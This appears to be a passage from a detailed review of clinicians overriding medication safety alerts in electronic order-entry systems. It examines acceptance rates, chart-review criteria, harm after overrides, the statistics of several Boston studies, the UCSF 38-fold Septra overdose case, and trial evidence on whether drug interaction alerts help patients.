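The acceptance rate fell for all three pairs, so a longer list of interactions cannot be the whole explanation. For amlodipine and simvastatin, the number of alerts almost quadrupled while the number of acceptances rose slightly. Wright and colleagues could not explain why the number of alerts for a single pair changed, but if the new system warned more often about the same patients, the acceptance rate would fall even if clinicians changed just as many prescriptions. The result for ciprofloxacin and warfarin is more worrying, because there were fewer alerts than before and less than half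 as many acceptances.

Several other things changed along with the database:

- **Severity.** The old system blocked the most dangerous combinations outright, interrupted for medium ones and showed the mildest as passive text. In the new system, every interaction alert interrupted and the clinician could dismiss it. The fall in acceptance of the most severe alerts from 100% to 8.4% is therefore largely a result of removing the hard stop.
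- **Timing.** Alerts used to appear when the clinician selected a drug. They now appeared when she signed the order, after she had filled in the details.
- **Effort.** The old system required a response to each interaction and a reason for each override. The new one made reasons optional and let clinicians dismiss a whole batch of alerts with one click.

A second change at the hospital helps separate the effect of alert volume from other effects. On 1 March 2016, the hospital hid the lowest-severity interaction alerts unless a clinician asked to see them. Interaction alerts fell by half, and acceptance rose from 9.1 to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9 to 9.2% for medium ones. Volume probably mattered, then, but reducing it recovered only a small part of the lost acceptance. Wright and colleagues think the lack of clear differences between severity levels mattered more. They cite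 earlier research on the old system, in which acceptance of medium-severity alerts rose from 10 to 29% after the hospital introduced those differences. The 2016 change is an imperfect test of volume because total medication alerts fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders, and clinicians who had already lost trust in the alerts may not have regained it within six months.

Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found a similar change in three of the hospital's intensive care units. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* compares the last quarter of 2011 with the last quarter of 2015. Overridden alerts rose from 1,030 to 5,535, although staff placed fewer orders in the later quarter. The override rate for interaction alerts rose from 72.9% to 97.0%.

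This comparison is less clean than the outpatient one because four years separated the two periods, and Wong and colleagues counted only medium-severity interactions in the old system but all interactions in the new one. The number of overridden interaction alerts grew 14-fold, but only about ninefold when the researchers counted repeated alerts for the same patient once. Still, override rates also rose for similar warnings. The rate for alerts about combining haloperidol, an antipsychotic, with other drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm rose from 73.2 to 96.2%. The rate for allergy alerts, which drew on much the same database before and after, rose far less, from 90.7 to 93.4%, though it had little room to rise.

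### What the log leaves out

Alert logs contain the warning and the response but seldom enough about the patient to judge whether the warning was right. In the intensive care study, staff overrode 96.1% of kidney alerts in the new system. Wong and colleagues had to examine the orders to learn that many of these alerts concerned potassium or magnesium, which staff had usually ordered as single doses or under the hospital's own protocol. The researchers considered these orders likely to be appropriate.

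Logs don't show whether anyone read the alert. When a clinician at the Brigham dismissed a batch with one click, the log recorded an override for every alert in it. The clinician might have read them all, or read only the first and missed a serious one below it. Accepting an alert at that stage could also take a lot of work. Some intensive care staff told Wong and colleagues that they had to re-enter all their orders to change one drug. An override in such cases may reflect that work as much as the clinician's opinion of the alert.

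The clinician may also respond to an alert after the log entry ends. Wright and colleagues counted an alert as accepted only if the clinician cancelled the new drug or stopped the old one. A doctor who kept a patient on both ciprofloxacin and warfarin but ordered extra blood tests to monitor bleeding risk would be counted as overriding the alert, even though monitoring is a standard way to manage many interactions.

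Alert logs can also undercount overrides. In the intensive care data, many alerts about drugs that older patients should take with caution had the status "cancelled", which suggested that clinicians had followed the advice. When Wong and colleagues checked the individual orders, they found that staff had ordered the drugs anyway and given them to the patients.

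## What chart reviews show about whether overrides are justified

An alert log shows that a doctor kept an order, but not whether that was the right decision. To find out, researchers take a sample of overrides, read each patient's chart and judge the decision against written criteria. This is slow, so they usually review a few hundred overrides out of many thousands.

### How reviewers judge an override

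Pharmacists, physicians and sometimes nurses use guidelines and earlier studies to write criteria for judging overrides of each type of alert. They try the criteria on real cases and revise them until everyone agrees. Two reviewers then judge the overrides independently and settle disagreements by discussion or asking a third person.

Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, describe their criteria for allergy alerts in intensive care. They considered an override inappropriate if all of the following were true:

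- The patient had the allergy on file.
- The reaction involved the immune system, as anaphylaxis does.
- The patient had not tolerated the drug since that reaction.
- The patient was not going through desensitization, in which staff give small, rising doses to build tolerance.

Suppose a resident orders cefazolin, an antibiotic, for a patient whose allergy list includes "cefazolin, hives, 2009", and she overrides the alert. The reviewer first checks that the software matched the right ingredient, because sometimes it matches the wrong one. In one case that Rehr and colleagues reviewed, someone had recorded a seafood allergy as an iodine allergy, which triggered a warning about amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine.

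In the cefazolin case, the match is correct, and hives can be an immune reaction. But the reviewer finds that the patient received five days of cefazolin in 2014, and the notes record no reaction. The third condition is therefore not met, and the override is appropriate. If he had received that course at another hospital, the chart might not mention it, in which case the reviewer would judge the same override inappropriate.

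Prior tolerance of the drug explained 30 of the 40 allergy overrides that Rehr and colleagues judged appropriate. It was also a common justification in a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings summarized on the patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet (2019). Reviewers in that study judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate. These alerts tend to recur because clinicians rarely correct the allergy list. Clinicians in the intensive care study changed only one of the allergy entries behind the 48 overrides.

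Researchers usually report how well reviewers agreed as kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Rehr and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 94% of overrides, for a kappa of 0.87. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### Two studies from Boston

In the outpatient study led by Karen Nanji, clinicians overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers examined 600 of the overrides and judged an average of 53% appropriate.

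Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts, and reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate.

The results differ greatly by alert type. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the 2020 systematic review by Poly and colleagues, lists the outpatient figures below and the inpatient figure for interactions.

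| Alert type | Appropriate overrides, outpatients | Appropriate overrides, inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 96.5% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
| Formulary | 57% | 82.5% |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% |
| Age | 39% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% |

Clinicians were nearly always right to override duplicate and allergy alerts in the hospital, which suggests that those alerts needed fixing. They were almost never right to override kidney alerts. One likely reason for the difference is that a duplicate alert can fire when a doctor deliberately combines two tablet strengths, while a kidney alert fires when there is evidence that the patient may not clear the drug normally.

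With differences this large, the overall percentage depends heavily on how many alerts of each type the reviewers sample. The simple average of the six inpatient figures is 61%, close to the reported 60%, so the overall result may weight each type about equally, regardless of how often it occurred.

Alsaidan and colleagues reviewed 307 overrides from Riyadh and judged 79.5% appropriate. They sampled about the same number from most alert types, even though duplicates made up about 80% of all overrides. Weighting each type by its actual number of overrides raises the appropriate share to about 87%.

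The Riyadh results also conflict with the Boston results on allergies. Reviewers judged overrides appropriate for only 23 of 37 drug-allergy alerts (62%) and only 16 of 37 alerts for newly recorded allergies (43%). These samples are small, but the gap from Boston's 92 to 96.5% is too wide to dismiss as chance. A hospital shouldn't rely on the Boston results to assume its own allergy alerts are usually safe to ignore.

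### Primary care clinicians who override most

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospitals had already removed many unimportant warnings from the software. The study covered medium-severity alerts, which warned of interactions likely to cause serious injury but let the clinician continue after giving a reason.

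The researchers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates among those who had received at least 20 of these alerts, and randomly selected eight overrides from each. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate.

This way of sampling probably makes the figure lower than it would be for all clinicians. Suppose two doctors each receive ten alerts, three of which are right. A doctor who overrides only the seven false ones is justified every time, while one who overrides all ten is justified only 70% of the time. But clinicians may also have high override rates because their patients trigger more false alerts, which would raise the figure. Taking eight overrides from each clinician also gives someone with a few dozen alerts the same weight as someone with hundreds.

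Inappropriate overrides were spread across many clinicians, with 37 of the 62 having at least three among their eight reviewed overrides. Reviewers judged 76% of the women's overrides appropriate and 56% of the men's, but the researchers did not adjust this comparison for other differences, such as which drugs each group prescribed.

The 68.2% also comes from a step before the chart review. A physician and a pharmacist first screened the drug pairs, using severity ratings and the published evidence. They classed some pairs as inappropriate, including sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. A pharmacist then read the charts behind the 338 remaining overrides to see whether clinicians had done what they said they would, such as monitoring the patient.

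They had done so in 214 cases, so only 43% of the original 496 overrides passed both steps. The first step may have been too strict for some of the others, because a drug pair that looks dangerous on a list can be reasonable for a particular patient. For example, a doctor might have told the patient to stop one drug before starting the other.

### Why results for interaction alerts differ so much

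Poly and colleagues summarize the share of appropriate overrides by alert type across their 23 studies. Some of their ranges do not match the individual results in their table.

| Alert type | Range in the review's summary | Range in its table of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 63.4–100% | 83–100% |
| Drug interaction | 0–95% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 14.3–57% | 14.3–57% |
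| Kidney function | 27–87.5% | 12–87.5% |

In the table, the 95% for interactions and the 63.4% for allergies appear only as override rates, so the summary probably includes them by mistake. Even without the 95%, the range for interactions is 0 to 84%, which still needs explaining.

The zero comes from Rehr and colleagues and rests on 15 overrides. They studied only cases in which the clinician had given "Inaccurate warning" as the reason, which accounted for 0.4% of interaction alerts in those intensive care units. Their criteria were also strict. They counted an override as inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at risk of the harm in the warning, however rare, so an override was appropriate only if the warning didn't apply at all. For example, a warning that an antacid blocks absorption of ciprofloxacin doesn't apply to a patient receiving the antibiotic by vein. Most of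 the pairs could disturb the heart's rhythm, and the doctors may have thought the risk acceptable because intensive care staff watch patients closely.

Whether an override is justified also depends on the severity of the alert. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* summarizes a study of more than 16,000 interaction alerts, in which reviewers judged 45.4% of overrides appropriate overall, but only 0.5% of those for the most severe interactions. The reviewers examined all 193 overrides in the most severe group and sampled 371 of the rest, so the most severe group made up a third of the sample but only about 1% of all overrides. Weighting each group by its share of all overrides would raise the overall figure to about 68%.

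Reviewers can reach very different conclusions about what seem to be the same alerts. Nanji's outpatient study included about 24,900 interaction alerts, 15.8% of its total, and clinicians overrode 60.2% of them. Slight and colleagues had 24,849 interaction alerts from the same three years, with the same override rate. Yet reviewers judged 12% of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 68.2% in the second.

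Unless Poly and colleagues miscopied the 12%, differences in patients or software can hardly explain this gap. Slight and colleagues focused on frequent overriders, which should, if anything, have made their figure the lower of the two. The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different criteria. Chance may also have played a part, because the outpatient study's 600 reviews were spread across several alert types.

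The difference is similar but smaller for kidney alerts. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) used records from the same period and judged 29.4% of overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's study.

Reviewers may also judge whether an overridden alert calls for action, rather than whether the override was appropriate. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overridden "very severe" interaction alerts they reviewed. The other 96.8% of overrides were not necessarily appropriate, because a pharmacist may see a real risk but decide that the patient can stay on both drugs. A hospital that counted only the cases needing action would conclude that its doctors were nearly always right, but it might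 conclude the opposite if it used Rehr and colleagues' criteria.

New software can also change the results. Poly and colleagues list two studies from intensive care units at the Boston hospital that switched systems in 2015. Reviewers judged 27% of overrides of kidney alerts appropriate in 2009–2011 and 87.5% in 2016–2017. The new system may have given doctors more warnings that they were right to dismiss, such as the potassium and magnesium alerts that Wong and colleagues found there in late 2015, so the increase may not mean that doctors became better at judging kidney alerts.

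### Whether the alert was right and whether the response was right

An override can be justified even when the alert was sound, though researchers often treat an appropriate override as proof of a bad alert. For example, a drug interaction warning may be accurate and worth showing even though the doctor has good reason to use both drugs and monitors the patient.

Studies also define "appropriate alert" differently. Alsaidan and colleagues judged whether each alert had fired according to its own rule, and 80% had. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists judged whether the content was medically correct and approved 82.7% of 647 alerts, most of them high-severity. The rejected alerts included warnings about dangerously high potassium from products that contain very little of it, such as a common laxative. Park and colleagues judged whether each alert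 suited the individual patient and helped the doctor, and only 7.3% of 382 alerts did both.

A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged the alert and the response in each case, including alerts logged as accepted. The table shows their results, with re-entered orders counted as overrides.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert suited the patient | 13 accepted | 15 overridden | 0 |
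| Alert did not suit the patient | 340 overridden | 8 accepted | 6 |

The doctors responded appropriately in 92.4% of cases, and 340 of their 355 overrides (96%) were justified. But when an alert suited the patient, they responded correctly only 13 times out of 28. The overall rate hid this because, as in the earlier worked example, most of the responses were correct overrides of false alerts.

The relevance figure covers only 20 alerts that doctors often overrode. Park and colleagues chose these alerts expecting them to be less relevant, and they left out interaction alerts. The result for suitable alerts is based on only 28 cases.

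Alerts logged as overridden were about as likely to suit the patient as those logged as accepted (7% versus 7.7%). At least for these 20 alerts, a hospital couldn't have used the log to tell good alerts from bad ones.

### Hindsight and agreement between reviewers

Reviewers see laboratory results and notes that did not exist when the doctor overrode the alert. They may judge an override more kindly if they know that the patient recovered than if they know that the patient bled.

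Some criteria for judging overrides use later events directly. Rehr and colleagues judged it inappropriate to continue a drug from home if the chart showed a possible adverse reaction to it during the hospital stay. Hiding everything written after the override from reviewers would prevent this, but then they couldn't check whether the doctor monitored the patient as promised.

The chart can also leave out what the doctor knew. She may have discussed the drug with a specialist, or learned from the patient that he had taken it for years, and recorded neither. Rehr and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such reasons and that interviews could have revealed them. The problem is worse in Park and colleagues' system, where doctors never enter a reason for overriding.

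High agreement between reviewers doesn't solve these problems, because kappa measures only how consistently reviewers apply the criteria. If the criteria count every prescription of fluoxetine with sumatriptan as inappropriate, as Slight and colleagues' did, two careful reviewers will agree on every such case even if the rule is too strict. The studies that judged 12% and 68.2% of interaction overrides appropriate reported kappas of 0.89 and 0.84.

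The kappa in Slight and colleagues' study also covers only part of the chart review, because one pharmacist reviewed all 338 charts in the second step and a physician independently checked only 80 of them. In Cho and colleagues' study of kidney alerts, the reviewers knew that they might be judging frequent overriders but, as a precaution against bias, did not know any individual clinician's override rate.

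A low kappa can also be misleading, because reviewers may still agree on most cases. Park and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.47 for whether the alert suited the patient and 0.28 for whether the response was appropriate. If two reviewers each call 92% of responses appropriate, they will agree on about 85% of cases by chance alone. A kappa of 0.28 then means that they agreed on about 89%. They would still have disagreed on about 11% of cases, which is more than the 6% of responses finally judged inappropriate.

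One way to test the criteria is to check whether patients come to more harm after overrides that reviewers judge inappropriate. Poly and colleagues' review includes an intensive care study that also tracked injuries, and patients in that study did come to more harm after such overrides.

### Alerts that clinicians wrongly accept

Most chart reviews sample only overrides, so they can't show whether clinicians were right to accept other alerts. In Nanji's outpatient study, clinicians did not override 74,594 alerts, but the review covered only 600 overrides. A mistaken dose warning may lead a doctor to give too little of an antibiotic, and a mistaken allergy warning may lead them to choose a less effective drug.

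Park and colleagues' results suggest that such errors may be common. Once they had reclassified re-entered orders as overrides, only 27 accepted alerts remained. The reviewers judged that the doctor was right to accept 13 of these and wrong to accept 8, and they could not decide about the other 6. These numbers are too small for a reliable estimate, but the share of wrong decisions was far higher among accepted alerts (8 of 27) than among overrides (15 of 355).

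## Harm after overrides in follow-up studies and case reports

A reviewer's judgment of whether an override was appropriate does not show whether the patient was harmed. In follow-up studies, researchers start with an overridden alert, check whether the patient received the drug, and search the chart for the kind of injury the alert warned about.

### Six intensive care units in Boston

In a prospective study at Brigham and Women's Hospital, adverse drug events were about six times as likely after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. Between July 2016 and April 2017, staff in six of the hospital's intensive care units overrode 88.5% of the 24,231 alerts they received about doses, allergies, drug interactions, kidney function and drugs that are risky for older patients.

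The researchers reviewed 2,448 of the overrides, from 712 hospital stays. The sample doesn't represent all overrides because the researchers had chosen the alerts in advance, partly because the alerts were common or warned of serious harm. Two pharmacists judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate.

Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides (67%). Two reviewers decided whether the drug had injured the patient, without knowing whether the override had been judged appropriate. They called an adverse drug event (ADE) definite if only the drug could have caused it, and possible if there could have been another cause, such as the illness itself.

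The researchers found 56 adverse drug events, or 3.4 per 100 overrides after which the patient received the drug. Four were definite and 52 were possible. Three of the definite events followed alerts that the drug matched an allergy on file. The trade outlet HealthLeaders describes two cases from the study in which doctors ordered a drug despite a documented reaction and available alternatives, and the patient had a similar reaction. Adrian Wong, who led the study, told the outlet that the doctors saw so many alerts that they might not have realized they had seen that one.

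At least 36 of the 56 events were a lengthened QT interval. This interval, measured on an electrocardiogram, is the time the heart's main pumping chambers take to activate and recover with each beat. Many drugs lengthen it, including some antipsychotics and antibiotics, and a very long interval can lead to a rhythm in which the heart no longer pumps blood properly. The researchers counted a QTc (the QT interval corrected for heart rate) above 500 milliseconds as an ADE even if the patient had no symptoms, and they acknowledge that other studies might not have done so.

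The one life-threatening event was also only a possible ADE. The patient arrived with a QTc of 535 milliseconds, already above the cutoff. A doctor overrode an alert about adding trazodone, an antidepressant, to ritonavir, an antiviral the patient took at home. The patient was also receiving quetiapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The drugs may have contributed, but so may whatever had lengthened the QTc before admission.

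### Injuries after appropriate overrides

The study reported 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gives the rates for each alert type, shown here with the number of overrides reviewed.

| Alert type | Overrides reviewed | ADEs per 100 inappropriate overrides | ADEs per 100 appropriate overrides |
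|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 277 | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 1,806 | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 41 | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 21 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 303 | 30.8 | 0 |

The simple averages of the last two columns are 16.5 and 2.74, so the headline rates seem to weight every alert type equally, with the 41 dose overrides counting as much as the 1,806 interaction overrides.

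This makes the headline rates a poor guide to how the 56 events divide. Applied to the 1,636 overrides after which patients received the drug, they imply only about 13 events after inappropriate overrides and 43 after appropriate ones. The rates for each type imply a different split. Some of them match only a few possible counts, as 17.6 per 100 matches 3 events in 17 overrides. Fitting the types to the overall totals gives roughly 28 to 36 events after inappropriate overrides and 20 to 28 after appropriate ones. The rates are then about 13 and 1.5 to 2 per 100, so inappropriate overrides still look much riskier.

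Even so, between a third and a half of the events followed overrides that reviewers considered justified, so these events would have occurred even if the hospital had prevented every inappropriate override. For example, a doctor may have good reason to give haloperidol, an antipsychotic, to a severely agitated patient, and the patient's QTc may still rise above 500 ms.

Part of the link between inappropriate overrides and ADEs may result from how the researchers defined both. Their criteria for judging overrides included the patient's baseline QTc. A patient who starts at 490 milliseconds needs only a small rise to count as having an ADE, and reviewers were probably also more likely to judge an override for that patient inappropriate. If so, the comparison partly reflects how long the QTc interval was before the patient received the drug.

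### Why the reported confidence interval is too narrow

After adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 6.14, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.63 to 7.71. The odds are the number of overrides followed by an ADE divided by the number not followed by one, and the odds ratio compares the odds after inappropriate and appropriate overrides. The precision of an unadjusted odds ratio depends on its standard error on the logarithmic scale:

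Standard error of ln(odds ratio) = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

The numbers of events after inappropriate and appropriate overrides are a and b, and the numbers of overrides without an event are c and d. Because c and d are large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from a and b. The standard error is smallest when the 56 events divide evenly between a and b, at about √(1/28 + 1/28), or 0.27. The narrowest plausible interval around 6.14 is therefore about 3.6 to 10.4.

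The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.13, which would require at least 240 events. The interval is also roughly symmetric around 6.14, whereas an interval for an odds ratio normally extends further above the estimate than below it. Adjusting for three patient characteristics would not usually make the estimate more precise. The real uncertainty is probably even greater than this calculation suggests, because many of the overrides involved the same patients.

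The wider interval still excludes 1, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. But the odds ratio could plausibly be 4 or 10, and an observational study can't show that the overrides caused the difference. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an extra 2.25 days in intensive care. Patients who stay longer have more time to receive alerts, so the longer stay may have led to the overrides rather than the reverse.

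### High-dose alerts and the checks that follow

In *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (2018), Wong, Rehr and colleagues followed up alerts in the same hospital's intensive care units about doses above the recommended maximum. Prescribers overrode 93% of 1,525 alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate, including all 262 for insulin infusions.

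| | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides reviewed | 1,259 | 159 |
| Patient received the drug | 791 | 20 |
| ADEs | 10 | 1 |
| ADEs per 100 overrides after which the patient received the drug | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| ADEs per 100 overrides | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The paper describes this as a fourfold higher risk after inappropriate overrides, with a p-value below 0.001. But Fisher's exact test, the method named in the paper, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for these counts, so chance could easily explain the difference. The fourfold figure also depends on one patient, who had a kidney injury and became confused while taking the antibiotic cefepime at a dose that staff had not reduced for poor kidney function. Reviewers rated this event as only a possible ADE.

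Patients received the drug after 63% of the appropriate overrides but 13% of the inappropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that a pharmacist, a nurse or another prescriber may have caught many of the errors. Fifteen of the overrides involved apparent typing mistakes, such as an extra zero. When all overrides were counted, adverse drug events were no more common after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones. Harm after an override therefore depends on the hospital's other checks as well as the prescriber's judgment, and the same mistake could be more dangerous in a hospital with fewer pharmacists.

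Five of the ten ADEs after appropriate overrides involved drugs that patients already took at home, such as morphine and the sedative alprazolam. A dose that someone tolerates at home can be too much when they are critically ill. Wong and colleagues considered all ten events non-preventable.

### Smaller counts of harm

An earlier study at the hospital found seven ADEs in a random sample of overrides. Patients in the sample had received the drug after 366 overrides, so the rate was 1.9 per 100, not far below the 3.4 in the later study. These ADEs were also more common after inappropriate overrides. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes the study as a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts that identified seven ADEs, which would be about one in 6,800, but the researchers looked for ADEs only in the sample.

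In one case from that study, a doctor overrode an allergy alert for vancomycin, an antibiotic, on the grounds that the patient had tolerated it before. The patient then developed a patchy rash, according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

In their comparison of the old and new software, Wong and colleagues found no adverse drug events after 43 overridden alerts about combinations the software classed as contraindicated. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a sample that small could contain no events even if the true rate were as high as about 7%.

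Outside intensive care, Weingart and colleagues followed up alerts at five primary care practices in *Physicians' Decisions to Override Computerized Drug Alerts in Primary Care* (2003). They found three adverse drug events among 122 cases in which the doctor prescribed the drug despite the alert and none among 67 in which the doctor did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.55). They concluded that the alerts fired too readily, since few doctors changed their prescriptions and few patients came to harm.

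The systematic review by Poly and colleagues lists this study as showing more ADEs after inappropriate overrides. But the study compared drugs that doctors prescribed with drugs they didn't prescribe, not appropriate overrides with inappropriate ones. It also can't establish that ignoring the alerts was safe, because with only 67 cases in the comparison group, it could easily have missed a real difference.

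### Alerts needed to prevent one injury

In *An Empirical Model to Estimate the Potential Impact of Medication Safety Alerts* (2009), Weingart and colleagues used prescriptions from 2,321 outpatient clinicians in Massachusetts and asked an expert panel how likely common drug interactions were to injure a patient. From the panel's answers, they estimated that alerts had prevented 402 adverse drug events in 2006, or one for every 331 alerts. A tenth of the alerts accounted for 60% of the prevented events, so a hospital could in principle turn off most of its interaction alerts and keep much of the benefit.

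The figure of 331 depends on the panel's judgment, because the researchers did not follow patients to see who was injured. The interquartile range for prevented ADEs was 133 to 846, or about 160 to 1,000 alerts per prevented ADE if the number of alerts stays the same. The model also assumed that accepting an alert removed the risk, although the replacement drug may have risks of its own.

The Boston studies suggest that the rate of harm after overrides depends heavily on which alerts a hospital counts. The six-unit study found roughly one ADE after an inappropriate override for every 70 to 90 overrides reviewed, and most of these were possible ADEs involving the QT interval. The high-dose study found one for 1,525 alerts. Neither figure is the number of overrides that would have to be avoided to prevent one ADE, because nobody knows what would have happened if the clinicians had followed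 the advice.

### The national cost of inappropriate overrides

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *The national cost of adverse drug events*, estimated the cost of inappropriate overrides in US hospitals. They used national data to scale up medication orders for 40,990 adult inpatients at Brigham and Women's Hospital, and took other inputs from published studies. Their basic model gave the following results for 2014.

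| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Adult hospital stays | 29.7 million |
| Medication alerts | 78.8 million |
| Inappropriate overrides | 5.5 million |
| Resulting ADEs | 196,600 |
| Cost of treating them | $871 million to $1.8 billion |

These figures imply that clinicians inappropriately override 7% of all alerts, that 3.6 of every 100 such overrides lead to an ADE, and that each ADE costs about $4,400 to $9,200. An error in any of these numbers changes the total in proportion. If only 0.6 of every 100 inappropriate overrides led to an ADE, as in the high-dose study, there would be about 35,000 ADEs a year, costing roughly $150 million to $320 million. That rate is based on a single event, so it isn't a better estimate, but it shows how uncertain the total is.

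The 7% may not apply elsewhere either, because changing the software can change both the number of alerts and the share of overrides that are justified, as happened when the Brigham switched to Epic. A hospital with a different database could have far more alerts but a much smaller share of inappropriate overrides.

The estimate also counts every ADE after an inappropriate override as preventable. Some patients would have had the same injury anyway, especially those whose confusion or abnormal heart rhythm was caused by critical illness. A fairer estimate would count only the ADEs that better responses to alerts would have prevented.

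Slight and colleagues estimated that clinicians and pharmacists spent 175,000 hours on the alerts, worth $16.9 million. That is about eight seconds per alert and no more than 2% of the estimated cost of the injuries. Extra alerts look cheap by this calculation, but it leaves out the cost of interrupting their work, harm from wrongly accepted alerts, and harm from treatment delayed by alerts that block an order.

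### A 38-fold overdose at UCSF

In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare immune disorder entered the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital for a colonoscopy. He normally took one tablet of Septra twice a day to prevent infections. Septra combines two antibiotics, trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole. Doctors specify the dose by the amount of trimethoprim, which was 160 mg per tablet. UCSF physician Robert Wachter describes what happened in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*.

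1. The boy weighed 38.6 kg, and the hospital required weight-based doses for children under 40 kg. The doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which the software converted to 193 mg.
2. This didn't match the 160 mg tablet. Following hospital policy, a pharmacist asked her to correct the order.
3. She typed "160", intending one tablet. But the order screen was still set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight and arrived at more than 6,000 mg, or about 38½ tablets.
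4. The software displayed an overdose alert, and she dismissed it.
5. The pharmacist, who was expecting an order for 160 mg, also received an alert and dismissed it.
6. A robot in the pharmacy packaged the tablets.
7. The nurse thought the dose was strange. She scanned the barcodes, which confirmed that the tablets matched the order, and gave them to the boy.

Some hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. Staff revived him, and he survived.

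Two trained people dismissed a correct alert. If either had compared the dose with one tablet, the error would have been obvious. Wachter also criticizes the alert's design, which did not make clear how extreme the overdose was. A hurried reader has little reason to stop at a warning that looks the same for a slight excess as for a 38-fold one.

The case also shows how several checks can fail together. The pharmacist had asked for the new order himself and believed he knew what it contained. The robot and the barcode scanner could detect the wrong drug or the wrong number of tablets, but they only checked the medication against the order, so they could not detect an error in the order. After the alerts failed to stop the order, the nurse's doubt was the only remaining check on whether the dose made sense, and the scan seemed to resolve that doubt.

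A single case can show that this sequence of errors is possible and point to specific repairs, such as displaying the unit more clearly or setting an absolute maximum dose, but not how often dismissed alerts lead to harm. People investigate and remember an overdose this extreme, but rarely a typing error that a pharmacist catches. In the high-dose study, patients received the drug after only 20 of 159 inappropriate overrides.

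The case also doesn't prove that alert fatigue was the cause. The doctor and the pharmacist both worked with frequent alerts, but she believed she had ordered a single tablet, and he believed he was looking at a correction he had requested. Either belief could lead someone to dismiss a warning even if warnings were rare.

### Whether interaction alerts help patients

Finding out whether alerts make patients better off requires comparing patients whose clinicians have the alert software with similar patients whose clinicians do not. Comparing appropriate with inappropriate overrides doesn't show this. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, searched for such studies of interaction-checking software from 1990 to the end of 2024. They found eight studies with 43,413 patients in total, and seven of the studies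 were randomized trials.

| Outcome | Odds ratio with alerts compared with no alerts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| Targeted adverse drug interactions | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

Alerts modestly changed what clinicians prescribed, but they did not significantly reduce the adverse interactions they targeted. The interval for those interactions runs from a 44% reduction in the odds to a 34% increase, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. Only one study reported a shorter hospital stay, and the difference was three hours.

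Mortality was 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Drug interactions cause only a small share of deaths, so it would be hard to show in a trial of this size that even a good alert lowers mortality.

The results are probably weak in part because each step from alert to patient reduces the possible benefit. Suppose a drug interaction alert warns about 100 patients, four of whom would be injured if they took both drugs. If clinicians accept 10% of the alerts but can't tell which patients are at risk, they prevent 0.4 injuries on average, which only a very large trial could detect. The same alert could prevent several times as many injuries if clinicians recognized the patients at risk.

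Holbrook and colleagues conclude that current evidence shows no major benefit from drug interaction alerts for outcomes that matter to patients, and they call for more accurate alerts that are better matched to the individual patient. Their findings apply to interaction checking as hospitals and clinics have used it, with many alerts and frequent overrides. The findings don't cover allergy or dose alerts, and they don't show whether alerting only for a short list of dangerous combinations would work better.

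## What clinicians say and record when they override

Many order entry systems prompt the clinician for an override reason, which she picks from a menu or types into a box. It is often the only record of why she kept the order. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, list several uses for it, most of which depend on the reason being true. After an injury or a malpractice claim, it can show that she knew about the risk. It can also save the pharmacist a phone call and help the hospital find bad alerts. Having to give a reason may also make her reconsider the order.

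### Reason menus at ten US sites

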